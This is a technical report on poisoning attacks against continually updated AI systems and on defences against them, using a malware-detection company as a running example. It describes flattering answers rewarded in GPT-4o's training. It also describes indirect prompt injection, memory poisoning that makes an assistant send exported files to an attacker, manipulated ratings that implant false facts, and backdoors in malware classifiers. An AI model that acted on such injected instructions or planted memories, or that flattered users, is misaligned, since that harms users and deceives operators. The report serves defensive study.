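Laboratory document stores also differ from real ones. *Confundo* (2026) notes that working systems split documents into pieces before indexing them, which can make published attacks much weaker than reported. For example, a split may separate the question that gets a text retrieved from the false claim that changes the answer. The paper warns operators not to rely on this for protection, because an attacker can design texts that survive splitting.

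An attacker can also split the harmful content between two documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 scenarios with a "sleeper" text that had no effect until the software retrieved a second text along with it. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios on GPT-5.3 and 14 on Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to compare the models precisely, but splitting the content this way is a problem for any filter that examines documents one at a time.

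### Hidden instructions

An attacker plants a false passage to change what the model treats as true about a subject. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker instead hides a command in a document, web page or email that the system will read, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the user. On the malware company's forum, a poisoned post might claim that customers should exclude their downloads folder from scanning, while an injected post might tell the assistant to ask every customer for their licence key.

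Injection can do more damage when the system has access to tools. ExecutiveGov, a US news site on government contracting, describes demonstrations in which researchers used injection to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to take over a smart home.

Zou and colleagues argued in 2024 that injected commands are easier to detect than false passages, and in their tests on the smallest store, injection succeeded 62% of the time and false passages 97%. But the "direct" attack, the most command-like of the five that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, was the most successful on GPT-5.2. A filter that detects only commands would miss the post about the downloads folder, because the post contains only a false statement.

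### Memory that acts later

A hidden instruction normally loses its effect when the conversation ends. It lasts longer if the assistant saves it. *Memory poisoning* means getting a false fact or an instruction into a system's saved memory, so that it influences later conversations. Write Mₜ for the contents of the memory after conversation t:

Mₜ = save(Mₜ₋₁, conversation t)

The attacker needs to influence only one conversation. For example, a customer might ask an assistant to summarise a report containing hidden text, which makes the assistant save a note that this user always wants exported files uploaded to an address the attacker controls. The note has no effect while the customer asks about other things. Six weeks later the customer exports a file, the software retrieves the note because it resembles the request, and the assistant sends the file to the attacker. By then the report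 is no longer in the prompt, and the note looks like the customer's own preference.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this kind of attack. Their attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant. The attacker could not see the model's parameters, its instructions or the saved memories, and took no part in later conversations. The researchers combined one reusable block of attack text with 700 pairs of documents and planted memories, using news articles, legal filings, program code and other realistic material. The attack has three stages:

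P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The success of the first stage, in which the model saves the planted memory, varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 saved the memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to trigger actions.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages separately, by placing memories in the system and starting new conversations. In their summary, they report that 60% to 89% of retrieved memories led to the action the attacker wanted, but in their introduction they give the same range for how often the system retrieved the memories. Their figures for the whole attack are easier to interpret. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversations designed to reveal its influence, and in up to 66% of tasks related to the planted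 memory. Ordinary requests would relate to a given memory less often.

Many memory systems save only selected facts. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get planted text through this selection.

The design of the memory also affects how an attack develops. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran agents with five different memory systems through 155 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker inserted text once into a tool's output, such as an email. All five systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Adapting the text to a particular memory system raised the success rate by roughly 2% to 31%.

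They also traced how the poison stayed in memory. Sometimes the software kept retrieving the original note. In other cases, the agent acted on the note and then saved a record of its action, which created a second poisoned entry. An operator who deletes the original note may therefore leave the second entry behind.

The delay makes these attacks hard to find in testing. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attacks, which the colleague describes in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security Newswire). Attacks that stay dormant until triggered and attacks that slowly shift an agent's behaviour could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Testers would have to follow an agent through a series of conversations to see these effects.

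### Planted memories outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported attempts to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Some companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. Some concerned health or finance, and one came from a security vendor.

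All 31 were real businesses. Free software makes such buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. Microsoft's findings are compatible with this if "attackers" means criminals and spies. The buttons Microsoft found show that ordinary companies already try to write to the memory of other people's assistants when it might bring in business. They are weak evidence about how common theft or sabotage by the same route is, because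 a search for advertising phrases would be less likely to find it.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an agent on Amazon's commercial Bedrock service. Hidden instructions altered the summaries that the agent kept of its conversations, so the instructions carried over into later conversations.

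A poisoned memory can also expose what else the assistant has stored. Chris Latimer, chief executive of Vectorize, said in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026) that he had found passwords and access keys in plain text in the memories of programming assistants. A malicious plug-in could search for them directly.

### Ratings as training data

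User ratings affect a system more slowly, because the operator has to train on them first, but they then affect every user. Even honest ratings can cause problems, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

According to OpenAI, the training software has the model write answers, scores them on several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 90% and the ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.72. If the weights are 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.71. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kind of weakening of the main signal that OpenAI described.

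The trial before release did not catch the problem, partly because it relied on similar evidence. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained to flatter will also do well in such a trial. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said that saved memories could also worsen flattery in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

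An attacker can deliberately bias ratings, as Almog Hilel, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker could only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker asked the model to choose at random between a false response and an ordinary one, then rated the false response up or the ordinary one down. After training on these ratings, the model was more likely to give the false response to people who had not asked for it. The researchers used this method to insert made-up facts and insecure programming habits.

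In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found that a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any request was considerably harder to plant than the narrower backdoors of earlier work.

Rare topics are probably the most exposed to false ratings. Suppose the malware company's assistant gets 100,000 ratings a month, but only 40 of them concern one little-used setting. An attacker who adds 60 false ratings on that setting supplies 0.06% of all ratings and 60% of those on the topic. The company would have to compare ratings within each topic to notice the attack. It could give ratings from new accounts less weight, as in the earlier example of spam reports. It could also use ratings only to select conversations for staff to review, which protects the model better but takes staff time. A company that releases a new version every few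 hours, as Cursor can, has little time for this review.

### Comparing documents with each other

Defences against poisoned text work either on the store or on what the system does with retrieved text. The 2026 survey of agent security reports that a poisoned store and an exploitable retrieval method need separate defences, because fixing one does not fix the other.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences that act after the false text is in the store. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the five attacks and three question collections.

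| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40–99% | 37–90% | 41–94% |
| Reword the question before searching | 34–99% | 32–92% | 32–95% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical (InstructRAG) | 13–37% | 15–45% | 45–92% |
| Filter out inconsistent passages (TrustRAG) | 32–87% | 31–82% | 40–78% |
| Read passages in separate groups and vote (RobustRAG) | 8–37% | 4–29% | 14–39% |
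| Compare passages with the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | 4–12% | 31–77% | 19–86% |

Comparing passages with what the model learned in training worked best on GPT-5.2. But the test used general-knowledge questions, many of which a large model can probably answer without any documents. A company uses a retrieval store mainly for information that was not in the training data, such as last week's prices, and the comparison is of little use for checking it.

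Voting was the most consistent defence across the three models, though some of the remaining failures may not be due to the attacks. On the HotpotQA collection, GPT-5.2 with voting gave the wrong answer in 32% to 37% of tests whichever attack the researchers used, while the rates without a defence ranged from 66% to 99%. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one article, and these are harder to combine when the model reads the passages separately, as it does with voting.

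The protection also depends on how many texts the attacker can plant. If one of five retrieved passages is false and the other four all answer the question correctly, the true answer wins the vote 4 to 1, but if all five are false, the false answer wins. Dahal and Xiong found a similar limit in a detector that used retrieval scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 responses containing the wrong answer when one passage was planted, but none when five were.

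Dahal and Xiong also measured the errors that defences introduce. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, their version of TrustRAG removed the wrong answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. They read all 40 pairs of responses and confirmed 16 of the improvements but only six of the new failures, because in the other 14 the model mentioned the false claim without endorsing it. As judged by the second model, TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11. With no planted text, it raised the number of responses containing the wrong answer by 12 in 100, though this count also includes responses that only mention it.

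Dahal and Xiong found that a simple prompt warning to be careful with unreliable evidence made the model endorse the false answer more often. Its endorsements rose from 35% to 61% on the HotpotQA dataset and from 42% to 55% on the Natural Questions dataset. But InstructRAG, which also uses sceptical instructions, did well on GPT-5.2, so operators should test such a warning on their own model before relying on it.

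Voting delays corrections, as does the rule that several websites must agree. Four forum posts with old advice will outvote a new manual page. The company could give official pages priority over forum posts, but then it has to know where each passage came from.

### Write permissions, labels and expiry dates

The most direct way to protect a store is to limit who can add to it. If only staff could write to the malware company's store, the false post about the downloads folder would never reach the assistant, but neither would a customer's fix for a fault that appeared yesterday. The company could keep forum posts in a second store and use them only when the manuals have no answer, but an attacker would then look for questions the manuals don't cover.

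The equivalent rule for memory is to save only what the user has written and nothing from documents, emails or web pages. This blocks the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues used, as long as the program that saves memories does not also read the assistant's replies, which may repeat the planted text. The rule does not stop Microsoft's summary buttons, because those put the instruction into the user's own message box. In that case, the assistant could show the proposed memory and save it only if the user agrees, but people may learn to dismiss this extra question.

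Source labels give each memory the kind of provenance record the company already keeps for its training files. Kasabji recommends them, along with review and expiry for memories from doubtful sources, and Latimer considers the origin of a memory the main thing to establish after an attack. Memories are harder to label than files because the software rewrites and merges entries. A new entry should carry the label of its least trusted source and the date of its oldest one. Otherwise, when an agent acts on a poisoned note and saves the result, the outsider's text will be recorded as the agent's own recent work. However, an assistant that reads a lot of outside email will soon have few memories with a trusted label.

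Expiry dates limit how long a planted memory can wait. Suppose a customer makes requests related to the memory once every 90 days on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives within L days is

1 − e^(−L/90)

This is about 98% for a memory that lasts a year and about 28% for one that expires after 30 days. Genuine preferences expire on the same schedule, so customers have to repeat them. The company can reduce this nuisance by keeping facts for a long time only if the customer has confirmed them.

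IT Pro's article gives no measurements for its recommendations, so operators can only estimate how much labels, expiry dates and write limits would hinder a working assistant. An operator could test each rule by running the assistant with and without it on the same past conversations, then counting the planted memories the rule blocks and the useful ones it loses.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

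Many systems also try to mark retrieved text as information rather than instructions. Microsoft lists this separation among its protections for Copilot, along with filters for known injection patterns. The separation can help against the forum post containing a request for licence keys, but not against the false claim about the downloads folder, because the assistant is supposed to take facts from retrieved text.

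A planted memory is difficult to classify in this way. The memory that a user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address is worded as a fact, but the assistant will treat it as an order. Kasabji therefore advises having a person approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and contracts. If the malware company's assistant could cancel subscriptions and received 30 cancellation requests a day, staff could manage the approvals. This safeguard covers only the assistant's own actions. If a customer follows its false advice and stops scanning the downloads folder, no one at the company has to approve that.

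## Testing an update and undoing a bad one

The malware company has to test each monthly version of its classifier before customers depend on it. Test data goes out of date, just as training data does. A test set frozen two years ago contains none of the malware families that have appeared since, so a new version can score well on it and still miss much of the malware customers now receive.

A test set drawn from last month's files is current, but it may be poisoned in the same way as the training data because both came through the same pipeline. Suppose 30 of 1,000 fresh test files are malware labelled "harmless", and the training data contains similar files. A poisoned classifier that passes all 30 is marked correct on each, while a clean classifier that blocks them is marked wrong. If the two do equally well on the other 970 files, the poisoned classifier scores three percentage points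 higher.

### Old, fresh and independent test data

The company can use both kinds of test set and add a small one with independent labels. The frozen set shows whether the new version has forgotten older malware that still circulates, and the fresh set shows how it handles current files. For the independent set, the company might draw 200 files a month at random from everything it receives. Analysts would run each file without seeing the classifier's verdict, the customer's description or a threat feed's label. At 80 files a day, this takes one analyst two and a half days and leaves 300 of the month's 500 checks for training data.

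The independent test files have to be kept out of training and stored where attackers can't read or change them. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls for isolating the model, the test data and the testing tools. An attacker who alters the test data can keep testers from examining the conditions in which the model fails, and even one who only reads it can learn how to make the model fail in use.

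An accuracy of 95% measured on 200 files has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Running both versions on the same files gives a more precise comparison, because only the files on which they disagree matter. If the new version is wrong on 12 files that the old one got right, and right on 4 that the old one got wrong, an equally accurate version would do at least this badly about 4% of the time.

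If engineers repeatedly use the same 200 files to pick the best of several versions, their choice will partly reflect which version happens to do well on those files. The company should therefore draw new files each month and move the used ones to the frozen set. Independent labels don't protect against clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned files are already labeled correctly.

### Testing in time order

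Many published malware detectors score high partly because of how researchers split the data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They rebuilt or reran two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and changed only which apps went into training and testing. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is the best possible.

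| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random division, all periods mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Splitting the data at random puts at least one member of nearly every malware family into the training set, so the detector has already been trained on a relative of most test files. In real use, new families appear that no training set contains. When harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, a detector can learn to recognise the period, for instance from functions that Android added later.

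An unrealistic share of malware can hide the whole problem. With 90% malware in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, close to the 0.98 and 0.97 from random division. But F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On such a test set, a program that labels every app malicious has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.95.

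*DRMD* (2025), a later study of malware detection, states the resulting rules. Training files must be older than test files, all test files must come from the same time window, and the share of malware must match real conditions. It also uses a measure from Pendlebury and colleagues, the *area under time* (AUT), which averages a detector's performance P over N successive test periods:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2

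A detector that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three consecutive months has an AUT of 0.725, and so does one that scores 0.7, 0.75 and 0.7. An operator should therefore look at the monthly scores too, since the first detector may be useless by the fourth month.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that following these rules is still not enough for a fair comparison. They trained detectors on one year of a dataset and tested them on the next. Over four such pairs of years, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, while another detector, MalScan, had 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only on the last year would have preferred MalScan. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average and spread over several divisions of the data, which here gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan.

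The source of the files mattered even more. One detector scored 0.81 when both training and test apps came from Google Play, and 0.26 when the test apps came from other markets. When the harmless apps came from one group of markets and the malware from another, it scored 0.94. After the researchers swapped the markets in the test set, it scored 0.08, because it had learned to recognise the market. The malware company risks the same mistake if it takes most of its harmless files from customers and most of its malware from threat feeds.

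Chow and colleagues report that 95% of the datasets they surveyed break at least three of their recommendations. Some of these recommendations are new, so earlier researchers could not have known about them, but the figure shows that few published scores meet the standard.

Other recent work also finds lower scores on later data, with similar complications. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) warns that obsolete apps in a dataset can inflate scores. But in its own test, harmless apps made up 84.9% of the earlier files and 32.7% of the later ones, so the changing mix may explain part of the decline. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that no way of dividing a single snapshot can reveal drift. The operator needs dated files that span a long period.

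The malware company has such dates in its signed arrival records, so it can repeat its monthly routine on past data. For each of the last 12 months, it would train on the preceding 12 months and test on that month. This tests the update procedure as well as the latest version. The results may be uneven, since the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

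### Releasing an update in steps

A new version that does well on stored files may still do badly in use, so the company can expose it to live files gradually. It should write down the stop rule for each step before seeing any results, or engineers will be tempted to explain away bad ones. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Comparison | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Offline comparison | Old and new version on all three test sets | The new version misses more malware on any set than chance would explain |
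| Silent running for a week | Verdicts of both versions on about 2,300 live files, with only the old version's taking effect | Analysts confirm more than five malicious files that only the new version passes |
| Limited release for a week | Confirmed errors among 20% of customers and among the rest | Confirmed errors are twice as common with the new version |
| Full release | Confirmed errors and a monthly random sample | Errors exceed the limit set beforehand, in which case the old version returns |

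Running the new version silently harms nobody, even if that version is bad. If the two versions disagree on 3% of the week's files, analysts have about 70 files to check, less than a day's work. Checking only those files will miss any that both versions get wrong, which is one reason to keep the random sample.

A limited release shows what happens when people act on the new verdicts, for example when a false alarm stops a customer's payroll program. A small company needs to include a fairly large share of its customers to learn much. If no error occurs in n files, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). The week's trial covers about 115 files with 5% of customers, and can rule out only error rates above 2.6%. It covers about 460 files with 20% of customers, which lowers the limit to 0.65%.

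Label delay weakens both trials, because ransomware that slips through on Monday may not act until the following month. The steps also make each update two weeks older by the time it reaches every customer. An attacker who benefits from the old version can exploit the stop rule by sending false complaints during the limited release, so the company should count only errors that analysts have confirmed.

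### Why average accuracy misses a backdoor

If 2 of 1,000 malicious test files carry a backdoor's trigger and the new version misses both, recall falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If no test file carries the trigger, recall may not change at all. An attacker who waits until the full release to use the trigger will also get the backdoor through silent running and the limited release.

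The National Academies point out that testing every possible trigger is infeasible. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' study could safely alter 17 features. If each feature took only ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ combinations, and testing a million a second would take about 3,200 years.

The company can instead look for plausible triggers in its own data by listing the features that have become much more common among files labelled "harmless" since the last update. It can then repeat the earlier installer test with each feature, comparing how many altered copies of known malware the old and new versions block. The test will miss a trigger that combines several features that are each already common.

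The company can check how well such tests work by deliberately training a backdoor into a trial version of the model, in an isolated system, and seeing whether the tests find it. The National Academies say testers should similarly check software that monitors a model in use by making the model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and confirming that the software detects it.

### Recreating today's conditions on labelled data

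The method that Leest and colleagues use to estimate accuracy before labels arrive, *counterfactual model testing*, can also show which repairs are worth making. For the music service's model, the steps are:

1. Take older examples whose outcomes are known.
2. Use the pipeline's logs to find what has changed since, such as how often a database lookup fails or how old the stored listening records are.
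3. Recreate each fault in the old examples. For a failed lookup, blank the same fields at the same rate. For outdated records, substitute the values that were on file a week or two earlier.
4. Reweight the examples to match today's mix of users, relying only on features that the faults did not touch.
5. Run the model and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

Repeating the test with one fault repaired shows what that repair is worth. With V for the model's score,

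gain = V(current users, all faults except one) − V(current users, all faults)

For missing values in the music data, the estimated gain in F1 was off by 0.016 on average. Recreating the faults without reweighting gave an error of 0.024, and assuming no gain from repairs gave 0.033.

The method can change what an engineer repairs first. In week 9 of the twelve-week simulation, the most useful repair was correcting a mix-up of monetary units. The full test identified this repair as the most useful but underestimated its benefit. A test that did not account for the change in the mix of users rated the same repair as slightly harmful. In week 12, replacing outdated listening records with current ones lowered F1 because the model then missed more of the subscribers who left.

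An operator could run the old and new versions of a model through the same recreated conditions before releasing the new one. Leest and colleagues did not try this or test their method in a live deployment, and they caution that their results may not extend to models that operators keep retraining. The method has a more basic limit as a security test: it recreates only changes the operator has already identified, so the recreated data will not include a trigger that nobody suspects.

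### Poison from month 4, found in month 9

Suppose an attacker begins sending poisoned files to the malware company in month 4, and staff discover this in month 9. The last clean version of the classifier is from month 3. Returning to it removes the backdoor at once, but also removes everything the classifier learned in the five updates since. Whether the company can recover that learning depends on what it kept.

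| What the company kept | Clean files it can train on | Newest clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of the model only | None | Month 3, inside the old version |
| All files, but no record of their sources | 60,000 | Month 3 |
| All files and their sources | 117,000 | Month 9 |

The 12-month window holds 120,000 files, half of them from months 4 to 9. In the last row, the company has traced the poison to accounts that sent 500 files a month, so it removes 3,000 files and keeps the rest. Being able to remove so few files is the main practical benefit of the lineage records, which the NSA guidance recommends partly because they help identify where modified data came from.

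The performance lost by running the month-3 version in the meantime varies. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of one established detector fell only from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. *Moirae* (2026) reports a steeper drop for an Android detector trained on apps up to 2016, whose accuracy fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. The company can measure its own loss by running the month-3 version on the independent test files from recent months. If the old version misses too much, the company might keep the current version and send every file with the known trigger to an analyst, but this could miss files with a second trigger, if there is one.

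Saved versions also help date the attack. Staff can add the trigger to 100 known malicious programs and run them through every version. If the versions up to month 3 block 96 of them, the month-4 version blocks 90 and the month-5 version blocks 35, the poison probably entered in month 4. But small amounts can enter earlier without a visible effect, so it is safer to check the suspect accounts' earlier files too.

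Removing the attacker's files doesn't remove all their effects. If the company used the classifier's own verdicts as labels, the versions from months 4 to 8 may have labelled other people's malware "harmless", and the company has to remove those labels too. Those versions also influenced which files analysts checked, and probably led them to check fewer files with the trigger.

The company then retrains the classifier, chooses a new threshold using files that analysts have checked, and repeats the tests, including the one with the trigger. It also needs the feature-extraction software used with each saved version, because an old classifier may give wrong results on features from newer software.

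All this assumes that the company still has files from before the attack. If it deletes files once they leave the 12-month window and the attack goes unnoticed until month 15, the remaining files cover months 4 to 15 and all of them are suspect. The company therefore has to keep files for longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden, which adds to the conflict with deletion rules.

### Tracing poison to its source

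If the company knows which malware got through but not which training files caused it, it can estimate each file's effect. An *influence function* approximates how the model's error on one test file would change if a training file z counted slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves. Staff would compute L(test) as if "harmless" were the right answer for the malware that got through. Training files with the most negative influence pushed the model hardest towards that answer, so analysts would inspect them first. *Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a method based on this idea for finding and removing poisoned data. For large networks, H is too big to compute exactly, and the approximations can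 rank files wrongly.

Retraining without whole groups of files is cruder but easier to interpret. If the company has 64 sources and one of them planted the backdoor, it can leave out half the sources, retrain and test the trigger, then repeat this within the half responsible. It will find the source in six rounds. The search can fail if several sources each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor alone, because the backdoor remains unless all of them are left out.

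### Machine unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch can be too expensive. *Machine unlearning* is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, under favourable conditions in which each method was given every poisoned example and a relatively large amount of computation.

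Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned image classifiers and language models. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, some made the model misclassify particular pictures, and one made a language model misjudge the sentiment of any text containing a chosen word, such as "Disney". None of the eight methods undid all the attacks, and how well a method worked depended on the task. The researchers concluded that the methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

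They also devised a test for traces that do no visible harm. They added random noise ξ to some training inputs and later checked whether the model still reflected it:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

The vector g gives the direction in which changing the noise-free input raises the model's loss fastest, and ε is the size of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the scores average zero. A higher average after unlearning means some of the noise's influence remains, even if the model's accuracy looks normal.

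Operators seldom know every poisoned example, and retraining can then fail too. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* manipulated 1% of the training data and found that retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to remove the harm. This is plausible because a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of examples. If an attacker planted 500 files and the company found 400, the remaining 100 would match the number that was enough in Yang and colleagues' malware experiment. Dropping everything from a suspect source is therefore safer than dropping only the files that look poisoned.

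One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple patch-based backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. This is the most encouraging result for unlearning here, but the backdoor was an easy kind, and the method can also badly reduce a model's accuracy.

More recent papers have not overturned the negative finding. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the poison. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely for language models, still describes frequent failures. Both papers rely on the earlier experiments, so they show that researchers still accept the finding but add no new measurements.

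*Revisiting the Past* (2025) proposes unlearning using saved versions of a model, mainly so that companies can honour requests to delete personal data. The method needs a version from before the unwanted data arrived, which is another reason for the malware company to keep its month-3 classifier.

Deleting data can do harm. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can plant data that is harmless until someone removes part of it, and *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a related attack on unlearning. An operator should therefore treat a deletion as an update and put the resulting model through the same tests and release steps as any other.

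### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices a formal version of such a procedure. A significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application, which poorly suits a model that needs frequent retraining. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the device. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

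Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update.

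Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining when hospitals buy new scanners. Each new version would have to catch at least 92% of strokes on 500 recent scans that specialists have labelled and that the company has kept out of training. A version that catches 90% fails and cannot go out under the plan. Extending the software to children would need a new application if the plan covers only adults. (The numbers are invented.)

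Fixing the pass mark before the data arrives prevents the company from lowering it for a disappointing update. It doesn't stop poisoning, because the FDA approves the procedure without inspecting every later batch of scans. A backdoored version could also catch 95% of strokes on ordinary test scans. The company can make the plan more useful against attacks by adding checks on where new scans came from, tests with suspected triggers, and conditions for returning to an earlier version.

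## Writing a threat model for a system that keeps changing

The malware company can't run every possible check on its data, so it has to decide which attackers to plan for and write that decision down as a threat model. Most published threat models describe a single attack on a finished model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the standard version at the time, in which researchers alter the examples in a test set and call the model robust if it still classifies enough of them correctly. The paper says it is unclear how this threat model applies to models in real use.

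### The one-time threat model

NIST's catalogue (Vassilev et al., 2025) classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, what they can control, and what they know. A classifier has two stages, training and deployment. An attacker may want to make the classifier unusable (*availability*), make it give answers that suit them (*integrity*), or extract private information from it (*privacy*).

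The catalogue lists six capabilities. Attackers may control the training data, the model, inputs at the time of use, or source code, and they may be able to query the model. The sixth, *label limit*, is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of the training examples. An attacker's knowledge can be *white-box* (everything about the system), *black-box* (little or nothing) or *gray-box* (something in between, such as how the company turns files into features).

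The entry for a malware author who wants to plant a clean-label backdoor would list a classifier, an integrity goal, gray-box knowledge, control of some training files but not their labels, and control of a later input. It would not cover the months between the training files and the later input.

MITRE ATLAS sorts the steps of an attack by purpose. Version 2026.07 has 16 purposes, called *tactics*, which range from gathering information about a target to damaging it. The Persistence tactic involves time, since it covers ways to keep a foothold when a system restarts or its passwords change. One example is leaving poisoned training data behind. MITRE's separate entry *Poison Training Data* adds that a trigger activates the planted weakness later.

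According to that entry, an attacker can get poisoned data in by compromising the supply chain or by first breaking into the system. A customer of the malware company needs to do neither, because the company invites customers to upload files and then trains on those files. "Supply chain" could be stretched to include customers, but a security team working from the entry might check only its vendors and its network.

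### What changes when the model updates

An attacker who fails against one version can try again on the next. If each monthly attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n months is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this comes to 46% after a year, so a single test that measures 5% greatly understates the risk over that year. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but an attacker who sees which files got through can improve, and a company that notices failed attempts can make later ones harder.

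Attackers can also work out the update schedule. A malware author might keep 20 programs that the classifier barely blocks or barely passes, and scan them every morning. If six verdicts change on the same day, the company has probably released a new version. After a few months, the author can predict the release date and estimate when the company stops collecting files for each update. If the company retrains after drift alarms instead, the author can set off an alarm to provoke an update.

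In a one-time threat model, the defender's measuring tools are fixed and the attacker cannot reach them. A company that refreshes its test files and its monitor's reference data every month loses this protection, because an attacker's files can end up in both.

Waiting costs the attacker little. A poisoned file stays in the training window for 12 updates, and the backdoor needs no further work until the attacker uses it. Meanwhile the company may delete the older files it would need for a clean restart. To retrain on a full window of files from before the attack, it must have kept files for

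length of the window + time the attack stayed hidden

With a 12-month window and an attack that stayed hidden for nine months, this is 21 months.

### Adding time to the threat model

For each possible attacker, the company can add six questions to the usual ones:

1. Which stages of the pipeline can this person write to?
2. How long does the access last?
3. How often can they use it?
4. How visible is each use?
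5. How long does it take to have an effect?
6. How far back can the company recover?

Wang and Feizi's earliness and duration describe the dates of one attack, whereas these questions describe the access that makes an attack possible.

A threat model can show whether staff have time to prevent harm by comparing how long an attack takes to have an effect with how long staff take to notice it. Suppose the company trains a new version at the end of each 30-day month and takes two weeks to release it to everyone. A file uploaded on the last day of the month affects every customer's protection after 14 days, and one uploaded at the start after 44. If staff need 30 days to notice a suspicious account, they will stop just under half of randomly timed uploads before full release, but none that an attacker times for the last day. A 60-day quarantine would raise the shortest delay to 74 days, which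 would always give staff enough time.

### The table for the malware company

The table compares three people. The *uploader* has ordinary customer accounts. The *feed supplier* sends 3,000 of the company's 10,000 new files each month, with labels. The *insider* is an engineer who maintains the pipeline. The answers are illustrative and assume that the company keeps all files and their source records for 24 months.

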